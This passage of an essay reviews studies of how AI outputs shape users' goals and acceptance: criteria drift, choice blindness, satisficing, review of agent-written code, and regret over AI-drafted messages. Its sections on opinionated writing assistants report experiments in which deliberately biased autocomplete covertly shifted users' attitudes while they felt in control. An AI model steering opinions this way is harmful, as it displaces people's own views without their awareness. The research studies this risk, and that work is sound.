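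*I*₀ ⊆ *I*₁ ⊆ … ⊆ *I*_T,

which means that each turn can add requirements but never removes any. There are also refinements that the user hasn't thought of but would adopt if an output brought them up. For example, a user knows only that she wants a poem about an animal. The assistant writes about a dog, and she realizes that she wants the animal to be a pet. She couldn't have asked for a pet at the start, because she hadn't formed that wish yet.

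When a user only adds requirements, as in the armchair example, she narrows the set of outputs she would accept, so whatever she accepts at the end would also have satisfied her original request. But when the writer decides that children should see the fox's face, she drops the view from behind, and the image she accepts may not fit what she first asked for. The IntentFlux experiments showed that models handle this kind of change badly.

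The dog example also raises a problem, because the same user might have realized that she wanted a wild animal if the assistant had written about a wolf. Both wishes refine "an animal", and either one would count as a discovery under the model.

*How Systems Treat Intent* (2026), a review of systems for creating things with AI, found that designers mostly build them to turn a stated outcome into a detailed specification, and pay less attention to whether users know what outcome they want yet. According to the review, users who don't know yet benefit from seeing candidates, while those who do mainly need a way to correct the system. The writer belongs to both groups, because she knows what she wants for the fox's back but not for the room.

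### Criteria drift

Users' standards for judging outputs can also change. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in nine professionals who had built products with language models. The participants had up to 40 minutes to create automatic checks for a model's outputs while thinking aloud.

The model had to name up to three well-known people or things mentioned in each of 100 tweets, describe each in a sentence, and leave out hashtags. A program called EvalGen suggested criteria for good outputs, and participants could edit these criteria. They then marked outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen looked for checks that agreed with their marks.

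People needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading led them to change those criteria. Shankar and colleagues call this *criteria drift*. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five also reinterpreted existing criteria.

An output can expose a gap in a rule. All the participants had a rule against hashtags, but when a tweet contained "#Nike", one didn't want Nike in the output at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. The first participant worked out what the rule meant to them only after grading several outputs. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," said a third, who was unsure about the same rule.

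Two participants at first rejected any output that listed something other than a proper noun. After seeing how often the model did this, they wanted to require only that *most* of the items be proper nouns. This change looks less like a discovery, because although they may have realized that the original rule was too strict, they may instead have lowered their standards to what the model could manage. One of them also gave two outputs bad marks only to be consistent with earlier grades, so even the marks weren't a reliable record of what this participant wanted.

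When asked at the end whether the checks agreed with their grades, participants gave an average rating of 3.8 out of 7. Shankar and colleagues attribute this low confidence mainly to participants' uncertainty about their own criteria. They doubt that more time would have resolved the uncertainty, because the criteria depended on the outputs. They compare participants to a court that keeps refining its standards as new cases arrive. But the sessions were too short to test this. The study also had no group that spent the same time thinking about its criteria without seeing outputs, so we can't tell how much of the drift the outputs caused.

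### Refinement or reaction to the examples

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) studied five dietitians, five math teachers, and ten people who had used such professionals' services. Before seeing any output, each participant read three requests, such as one for dietary advice, and wrote rules that a good answer should follow. They then read three answers to each request, from different models, and revised or added to their rules.

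Some of the new rules clearly drew on professional knowledge the experts already had. For example, a dietitian added a rule that answers should not include the paleo diet or carb cycling after an answer recommended diets the dietitian considered potentially harmful.

Other rules described features of the answers participants had seen. After reading an answer that began by calling a breakfast cereal a poor choice, a dietitian wrote that answers should say "right away" whether a food is ideal. Before seeing the answers, neither the dietitians nor the math teachers had written any rules about visual formatting. Afterward, the dietitians had added an average of 1.4 such rules and the math teachers 1.8. The dietitians also went from having no rules about making answers understandable to an average of 4.2.

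Szymanski and colleagues ask whether this is genuine drift or a reaction to the particular outputs. They compare such a reaction to overfitting, in which a machine learning model adapts so closely to its training examples that it does badly on new ones. The dietitians may have cared about formatting all along without thinking to mention it, or they may have liked the bullet points they saw.

The study can't show whether seeing the answers changed what participants wanted, because everyone saw the same answers. The researchers also asked participants to revise or add rules in the second phase, so some change was likely whatever the answers contained. One way to test this would be to give two groups different answers to the same request. If both groups then wrote similar new rules, those rules would probably reflect standards the participants already held.

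### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Researchers have used this kind of comparison to study writing assistants, but with outputs that were biased on purpose. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant biased for or against social media. Those with an assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it, and significantly more likely to say afterward that they shared its opinion.

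*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) investigates how this happens, using logs from 1,291 of those writing sessions. The assistant offered text at the cursor whenever a writer stopped typing for about two seconds. The researchers also ran the task with 19 new participants and interviewed each one right afterward, playing back the session and pausing it to ask what they had been thinking.

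Many writers had barely begun to collect their thoughts when the first suggestion appeared. They switched from working out their own views on social media to considering whether they agreed with the suggestion. One participant said, "I'm not in my head thinking. I'm reading." In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, partly because they spent much of their time evaluating suggestions. A suggestion was on screen for about 110 of their roughly 250 seconds.

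When a writer saw at least one suggestion about a topic, the odds that the topic appeared in the essay were 3.97 times as high. A topic that would otherwise appear in 20% of essays would then appear in about 50%. In the text that people typed themselves, the odds were still 1.65 times as high, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

These figures somewhat overstate the assistant's influence, because the suggestions continued what people were already writing. Someone who had started a sentence about addiction was more likely to get a suggestion about addiction, and might have written about it anyway. Bhat and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis isn't strictly causal.

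Comparing the two assistants avoids most of this problem, because the experimenters decided who got which one. People with the positive assistant wrote more about global connections, and people with the critical one wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness. The assistants' biases therefore affected what people wrote about.

Suggestions could also influence writers who rejected them. Two participants disagreed with their assistant so strongly that they wrote counterarguments, so its suggestions still determined their topic. Another participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

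Participants nevertheless felt in control, since they could reject or change any suggestion. One denied being influenced, explaining that "in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions". Another noticed that they had moved away from a neutral position and didn't mind. Participants could choose which suggestions to keep, but they had no control over which ideas the assistant offered. Filtering in general has this limit, which is hard to notice because users never see the ideas a system leaves out.

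### Attitudes before and after writing

In March 2026, Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published two further experiments in *Science Advances*. Dolan (2026) gives their main results in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

In one experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized tests in education. Some wrote without help, and some had an assistant that suggested phrases of about 24 words in favor of the tests. Another group saw a list of the assistant's arguments before writing, so that the researchers could test whether the arguments alone changed people's minds.

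On a five-point scale, people who wrote with the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote without help. The assistant also had a stronger effect than the list, so new information can't fully explain the change.

Attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggested text. This result is less certain, because people who reject every suggestion may differ from the rest in other ways. But it agrees with what Bhat and colleagues heard from participants who argued with their assistant.

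In the other experiment, the researchers measured the attitudes of 1,097 participants weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The attitudes of those with a biased assistant shifted toward the assistant's position, while the control group's didn't change. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

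Most participants thought the assistant was reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced them. Warning people about the bias before they wrote didn't reduce the shift, and neither did telling them afterward.

The experiments don't show why attitudes changed. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had just written, inferred their opinions from it, or had the assistant's arguments fresh in their minds. The researchers also measured only short-term effects, so the changes may have faded.

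### Telling discovery from displacement

Seeing an output can help a user *discover* a wish that follows from what she already cares about, or it can *displace* her wish with a different one. Both feel like a change of mind, and both can leave her satisfied. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) makes the same point about AI systems in general: developers who judge a system only by how well it satisfies the preferences people express can't tell whether it respects people's choices or shapes what they want.

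One way to tell whether a user's goal has changed is to record it beforehand. The attitudes measured weeks before the second autocomplete experiment provided such a record, which was much more useful because the control group showed that opinions didn't drift without the assistant.

But a record of a goal contains only what the person could say at the time. The dietitians may have had preferences about formatting even though their first lists had no rules about it. The record also doesn't show the difference between the user who ends up with a pet and the one who ends up with a wild animal, since both still have the animal they asked for. Writing the goal down might even help create it, if people form preferences when asked for them.

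Another option is to ask the user later whether she still wants what she chose. The job experiment gives some reason to do this, because a week after choosing, the students' ratings of how desirable each feature was had returned to about where they started. When Simon and colleagues repeated the experiment with 82 students, the shifts faded within 15 minutes. If the writer's enthusiasm for the armchair is gone by the next morning, it was probably a by-product of choosing.

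The recovery wasn't complete, though. The importance of the chosen job's drawbacks had fallen from 5.7 to 4.6, and a week later it had risen only to 4.75. The group was small, so this may be noise. Simon and colleagues also told the students that both companies had moved out of state, so they no longer had a choice to defend. A writer who has already put a picture in a book has more reason than those students did to keep liking what they chose.

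If a user still endorses a wish later, that shows the wish has lasted, but not where it came from. A person could adopt an opinion from a biased assistant and hold it for years. Her explanation of the opinion wouldn't establish its source either, since people can sincerely explain choices they never made, an effect known as *choice blindness*.

The remaining test is whether different outputs would have led her to want something else. Nobody can run this test on a single user, because she can't unsee her first picture and start with a different one. Researchers can run it on groups by randomly assigning what each person sees, as they did with the writing assistants. The people in those experiments would have written about different things if they had been assigned a different assistant.

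That result alone doesn't prove displacement. Someone with no views about furniture may end up wanting an armchair if shown an armchair, or a bench if shown a bench, but she had no earlier preference to displace. It therefore helps to combine the test with a record of the user's original goal.

| | Different outputs lead to the same new wish | Different outputs lead to different wishes |
|---|---|---|
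| The new wish fits the original goal | The user has discovered a requirement | The outputs have filled in an open detail |
| The new wish contradicts the original goal | The user has corrected her goal | The outputs have displaced her goal |

The view over the fox's shoulder is probably a discovery, because almost any picture from directly behind would have hidden the book and led her to the same conflict. The armchair is a detail she left open and the model happened to fill in. Her decision to show the fox's face contradicts her original goal and is harder to classify. If writers who first see a fox from behind come to the same conclusion about children and faces, she has corrected a mistake, but if only those who first see a face change their minds, the picture replaced her goal with a new one.

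Filling in an open detail can also matter more than it does with furniture. If a person has no opinion about fracking, an assistant that gives her one isn't replacing a view she already held, but we might still object if a company chose that opinion for her. When a random seed determines what a table looks like, no one is trying to influence the user, so we can't use that example to decide what kinds of influence are acceptable.

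Displacement is also harder to detect with ordinary models than with opinionated assistants. The biased assistants pushed everyone in a group the same way, so the group's average moved. An image model that shows one user an armchair and another a bench may change what both want without moving any average. A better measure would be whether people who saw the same pictures end up wanting more similar things than people who saw different ones.

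### Suggestions nobody asked for

Outputs probably influenced people more in the writing experiments than they do when someone revises a prompt. The assistants had instructions to take sides, and they offered text before the writer had finished thinking. Bhat and colleagues warn that influence may be weaker with neutral models or with chat-based tools, where users ask for help when they want it. The fox writer had to type a request before she saw any output, so she formed at least part of her goal by herself.

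There are also reasons to expect a finished picture to influence the writer strongly. An inline suggestion proposes a phrase or a sentence, while a picture settles the furniture, the lighting and the viewpoint at once. The writer didn't ask for most of what is in it. She then responds to the picture in her own words, much as the participants elaborated on suggestions in theirs. None of these experiments directly compared the influence of pictures with that of inline suggestions.

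Bhat and colleagues recommend that designers use inline suggestions mainly when a writer already has a clear direction, and that they offer several alternatives instead of one polished text. For pictures, the alternatives would have to differ in ways the user hasn't considered. Small variations on her latest choice help when she is working toward a fixed target, but they would probably all keep the armchair. If she also sees the fox on a bench and on the floor and still prefers the armchair, she has better reason to think she likes it for its own sake.

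## How users come to accept an output

Suppose a user stops comparing pictures and saves one with a lamp on the left, though she had imagined it on the right. If she noticed the difference but kept the picture because another round would take too long, it is a *deliberate compromise*. If she noticed and decided that the lamp looks better on the left, it is a *welcome surprise*. If she didn't notice, it is an *unnoticed mismatch*.

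She clicks the same button in each case, but the cases differ in whether she knew about the lamp and whether she would take a corrected picture if she could have one without effort or expense. If she compromised, she knew and would take the correction. If the lamp was a welcome surprise, she knew but would turn the correction down. If she overlooked the lamp, she didn't know but would take the correction. If she didn't know and wouldn't bother with the correction, she never cared where the lamp stood. The Copyright Office's idea that a user accepts the system's interpretation fits a compromise or a welcome surprise much better than an oversight.

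### Good enough

A user who knows exactly what is wrong with a picture still has to decide whether another attempt is worth the effort. The economist Herbert Simon coined the word *satisficing* for taking the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best one.

If each picture has a 10% chance of being good enough for the writer, five tries will give her at least one acceptable picture 41% of the time, even if her prompt revisions don't steer the model.

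Her chances improve if her standard falls. Suppose she would accept 10% of pictures on the first try, 15% on the second, and then 20%, 25% and 30% as she grows less demanding. The pictures are no better than before, but she now has a 68% chance of accepting one of the five. If she can also go back to pictures she rejected earlier, the chance rises to 83%, because a picture then only has to meet her last and lowest standard. Someone who saw only that her acceptance rate for new pictures tripled from the first try to the fifth could easily mistake this for growing skill.

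Settling for less can be perfectly sensible. Suppose pictures score anywhere from 0 to 100 with equal probability, and each try costs the writer *k* points' worth of time and patience. If her best picture so far scores *t*, one more try will improve on it by an average of

(100 − *t*)² / 200

points. She should stop when this is less than *k*. If a try costs her half a point, she should hold out for a score of 90, which one picture in ten reaches. If it costs 4.5 points, she should settle for 70. Pyae's participants, who often waited a quarter of an hour for a three-dimensional world, had good reason to be less demanding than someone who gets twenty-four drafts at once.

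In this calculation, the best standard stays the same from one try to the next. If the writer's standard falls during a session, something else must have changed. She may be getting tired, so each try takes more effort, or she may have learned from the first few pictures that good ones are rarer than she thought. She may also have started to like what the model draws, in which case her goal has changed and she isn't compromising.

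### Choices that users don't notice

Guidelines for AI products usually tell designers to make a system's mistakes easy to dismiss or correct. In *AI-Resilient Interfaces*, Glassman, Gu and Kummerfeld (2024) argue that this advice skips two steps. Before users can correct a choice the system has made, they have to notice it and have enough context to judge whether it suits them.

Glassman once searched Google for the chance of having fraternal twins at different ages. An AI-generated answer listed rates for women over 35, some of them above 6%, and a second automatic answer further down the page gave the same figures from the same website. According to the website, the figures covered only women who had used assisted reproduction, where doctors often transfer several embryos at once, and the rate for women under 35 was even higher. Both answers left this out, and nothing on the results page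 indicated that anything was missing. When Glassman looked up the recommended dose of folate in pregnancy, however, two answers differed by a factor of ten, which prompted her to open the sources.

Glassman and her coauthors distinguish several ways a choice can go unnoticed. A spam filter hides the messages it wrongly removes. A small change in a picture may be visible but outside the part the user is checking. People also tend to overlook whatever stays the same across the options. In an earlier study of design prototypes, participants who saw two versions commented on the differences and neglected what the versions had in common. If all four of the writer's foxes are watercolors, she may compare their poses without considering whether she wanted a watercolor.

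Glassman and colleagues describe an alternative to AI summaries as an example of better design. A language model identifies which words in a document matter least, and the program prints them in lighter shades of gray. Readers can skim the black text and still read the rest if they disagree with the model. Readers of the shaded text answered comprehension questions more accurately and faster than readers of ordinary text. Earlier versions let readers hide the gray words, which defeated the purpose, because readers can't object to the removal of words they never see.

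Showing the original in gray works for summaries because a complete original exists. A newly generated picture has no original, so the nearest equivalent might be a list of the details the system filled in by itself, like the form for app designers that is automatically filled in again after each screen. But the list could also leave something out, which is why Glassman and her coauthors are wary of using one AI feature to check another.

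### Choice blindness

*AI-Resilient Interfaces* argues from examples and doesn't measure how often people overlook a system's choices. Psychologists have measured a related effect, choice blindness, by secretly changing what people chose. In a 2005 experiment, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, swapped the faces, and asked them to explain their choice. Participants noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, as Wu (2026) recounts in *Aligning to Illusions*, and they gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had never made.

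Wu tried the same trick on people comparing AI responses, as annotators do to produce training data for language models. Fifty online participants each read 20 pairs of responses and picked the better one in each pair. After some of the choices, a new page showed only one response, under the words "You selected this response as the better one", and asked for a justification. Four times per participant, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants failed to report 91% of these 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none.

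Given two answers about why people call Lucifer the morning star, one participant picked the one that explained the link with the planet Venus. The page then showed the other answer, which wrongly called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised it for "specific and accurate information".

But the 91% overstates how many people were fooled. Wu had language models compare each justification with both responses.

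| What the justification contained | Share of the 200 swaps |
|---|---|
| A statement that this wasn't the chosen response | 9% |
| Content from the response the participant had really chosen | 34.5% |
| Content from the swapped response | 21% |
| Only vague praise | 35.5% |

Only the 21% clearly adopted the swapped text. Those who described their real choice may have remembered it and barely looked at the page. Some participants suspected something but didn't object. Nine who had reported no swaps later described the manipulation in a questionnaire.

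Participants also had little reason to care. The texts were unfamiliar, participants had no use for the answers, and they could no longer see the two responses side by side. Their choices matched the dataset's existing labels only 56.1% of the time, where chance would give 50%. If they found the two responses in many pairs about equally good, a swap would have made little difference to them.

The writer's situation is different because she wanted to see the fox from behind before she typed anything, and she can check the viewpoint at a glance. So although Wu's result suggests that a user's reasons for keeping a picture are weak evidence that it is the one she originally wanted, it doesn't mean that people overlook nine out of ten departures from their own goals.

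The conditions are more alike when a model revises a long text and returns only the new version. The user can't see the old one, and an altered sentence may read as smoothly as the one it replaced. Researchers could adapt Wu's method to this case by letting people revise their own writing with a model, secretly undoing one of the changes each person asked for, and counting how many people notice when they can see the earlier version and when they can't.

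People who don't notice a mismatch can also come to prefer what they were given. Wu cites a later experiment in which the swapped faces influenced people's later choices, and another in which secretly reversing people's answers to political questions shifted how they intended to vote. If the writer doesn't notice that the lamp has moved, she may come to want it on the left in the next picture too.

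### Does revising make people check more?

Someone who goes several rounds with a model has more chances to spot a mistake. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, published figures on this in its *AI Fluency Index* (2026). The index used AI classifiers to look for eleven behaviors, such as checking facts or giving examples, in 9,830 conversations from one week in January.

In 85.7% of the conversations, users built on earlier exchanges instead of accepting the first answer and moving on to a new task. Users were 5.6 times as likely to challenge Claude's reasoning in these conversations as in the others, and four times as likely to point out missing context.

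The 85.7% covers only conversations with several exchanges, so it isn't the share of all requests that people revise. Anthropic left out anyone who read one answer and stopped. Those people may have been happy with the answer, or they may have missed something.

The link between revising and questioning doesn't show that revising makes people more careful. Noticing a flaw could instead lead a user to ask for another version. Careful people and people with difficult tasks may also do more of both.

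Conversation length alone could produce such a link, and Anthropic's comparison doesn't adjust for it. Suppose every user message has the same 2% chance of questioning Claude's reasoning. Then 4% of conversations with two user messages would include such a question, compared with 22% of those with twelve, even though users were no more careful in the longer ones.

In the same data, more revising did not always come with more checking. About 12% of the conversations produced something like a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. In these, users were more likely to clarify their goal (by 14.7 percentage points) and to revise (by 9.7 points). But they were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 points), check facts (by 3.7) or question the reasoning (by 3.1).

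Users may be discouraged from questioning work that looks finished, but Anthropic points out that they could also be checking it elsewhere. A programmer learns more by running the code than by asking Claude whether it works, and that test doesn't appear in the conversation. Accuracy may also matter less for some of this work, such as web page design.

Researchers could settle the matter by planting mistakes in a document and asking a random half of participants to revise it once before accepting it. The closest evidence so far comes from Zheng and colleagues' experiment with clarifying questions, where people who had an extra exchange with the assistant overlooked more mistakes. But those people answered questions before seeing a plan, rather than criticizing a draft.

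### Code that developers haven't fully read

Much of the field evidence on acceptance comes from software development, where tools record what people keep and discard. Developers also give their reasons in surveys. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 users of coding agents in August and September 2026 for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Half agreed that they sometimes approve code they don't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long.

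These developers are compromising deliberately, since they know they don't understand the code. But they don't know what, if anything, is wrong with it, so choosing not to read it closely can let through mismatches that nobody notices.

Of the developers, 52% said they carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Yet 61% of those reviewers often let an agent take at least one type of action, such as opening sensitive files or connecting to outside services, without looking closely at the request. Careful code review can miss such actions because they may leave no trace in the finished code.

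People may exaggerate how carefully they work, and careful reading doesn't catch everything. In the same survey, 51% said it was difficult to spot problems in agent-written code that looks plausible.

Logs of real work avoid some of these problems. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 coding sessions from developers who agreed to share them. In 41% of the sessions, an agent wrote practically all the code that the developer then committed (saved to the project's history). Developers kept 65.0% of the agent's code in these sessions, compared with 55.9% in sessions where the developer and the agent each wrote part of the code.

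Baumann and colleagues say that the higher figure could reflect better output or less scrutiny. Developers corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of their prompts, whether or not they were writing code themselves, so they weren't accepting everything. But a developer can report that a button doesn't work without having read the code behind it.

Security flaws are harder to notice just by using a program. An automatic scanner found 0.47 new weaknesses per thousand lines when the agent had written nearly all the code, and 0.15 when developers had written part of it. Few developers would want these weaknesses, so they probably didn't notice many of them. However, such scanners raise false alarms, and the difference may partly reflect the kinds of work people leave entirely to an agent.

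*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tracked 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents in 2025. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second. The number of comments on specific lines fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of pull requests from humans in the same projects fell over roughly the same period, so the reviewers hadn't become more lenient in general.

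This looks like a falling standard, and Yu and colleagues think habit under a growing workload explains it best, though they acknowledge that the agents may have improved. They treat the drop in comments as a sign of less effort, but a reviewer could read every line of a good pull request and have nothing to comment on. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to know how many faults the reviewers missed.

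Some agent-written code gets no recorded review. *Who Approved This?* (2026) cites a study in which most AI-generated pull requests received no human review, and *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) cites similar findings. But the developer who ran the agent may have read the code before submitting it, and the project's public record wouldn't show that.

### Messages that people regret sending

People also accept much AI-written correspondence without changing it. *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025) describes a study of email replies on phones. For nearly 80% of the suggestions they accepted, participants did not use the text box that let them refine a suggestion first. They built 30% of the emails entirely from suggestions and made no edits afterward. An unedited suggestion is enough for many emails, so these figures don't show that participants were careless.

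Regret would be better evidence that a message didn't say what its sender wanted. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated system to classify and summarize 1.5 million Claude conversations. They found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached them on, typically to a romantic interest, a former partner or a relative. Many senders regretted it, often immediately. One wrote "it wasn't me", and another "I should have listened to my own intuition".

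The first remark sounds like someone who noticed only after sending the message that the words didn't fit. The second suggests that the sender had doubts but sent it anyway, as a compromise or in deference to the machine.

We can't tell how common such regret is from fifty cases in 1.5 million conversations. Sharma and colleagues could detect it only if the user returned to the same conversation and mentioned it, and most people who regret a message probably don't tell the chatbot that wrote it.

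Regret can also mislead in the other direction. Many of these messages led to quarrels, rejection or a blocked number. A person whose message was badly received has a reason to disown it, even if it said exactly what they meant at the time. Someone whose message sounded just as unlike them but got a warm reply might never think about the wording again.

User ratings from a separate sample show how much the timing of a judgment could matter. Conversations in which users let Claude make a personal decision for them or script what they would say were rated positively more often than average. Conversations with signs that the user had acted on Claude's words and regretted it were rated positively less often. A developer who collects ratings before users have seen the consequences will therefore tend to count some of these messages as successes.

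### Remembering whose idea it was

Users who are asked later whether they got what they wanted may no longer remember which parts were their own idea. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2026) asked 184 people for solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean. Each participant produced 40 short ideas and then a sentence explaining each one, using a chatbot for half of the ideas and half of the sentences. A week later, they saw the sentences again and had to say whether they had produced each idea and each sentence alone or with AI support.

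| Idea | Sentence | Correct about the idea | Correct about the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Own | 92.4% | 91.5% |
| With AI | Own | 37.7% | 79.0% |
| Own | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% |

When the idea came from the chatbot and the participant wrote the sentence, participants correctly identified the source of the idea only 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, so they usually claimed the chatbot's idea as their own. In these cases, they were right slightly less often when they were more confident. Participants also overestimated how well they had done overall, by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences.

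The test probably contributed to this. Participants saw only the sentences, and 58% said they had used clues such as tone, grammar or length to work out the source. A sentence in a person's own style would suggest that the idea was theirs too. Zindulka and colleagues also used problems in which participants had no personal stake, so the writer may remember more about a picture for her own book.

Revising a prompt usually mixes the user's ideas with the model's. For example, the model introduces an armchair, and the writer then asks for a green armchair by the window. The later prompt is in her own words, so if she rereads it a month later, she could easily conclude that the armchair was her idea. What people say publicly about authorship is no more reliable. *The AI Ghostwriter Effect* (Draxler, Werner and colleagues, 2023) found that people often didn't name AI as the author of a text even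 when they didn't feel the text was their own.

Feeling in control isn't good evidence that users got what they wanted either, since people who wrote with biased assistants also felt in control. A researcher could learn more by recording a user's goal before she starts prompting. When she saves a picture, the researcher could ask her to list every difference she sees between it and her goal, point out any she missed, and offer to correct them all for free.
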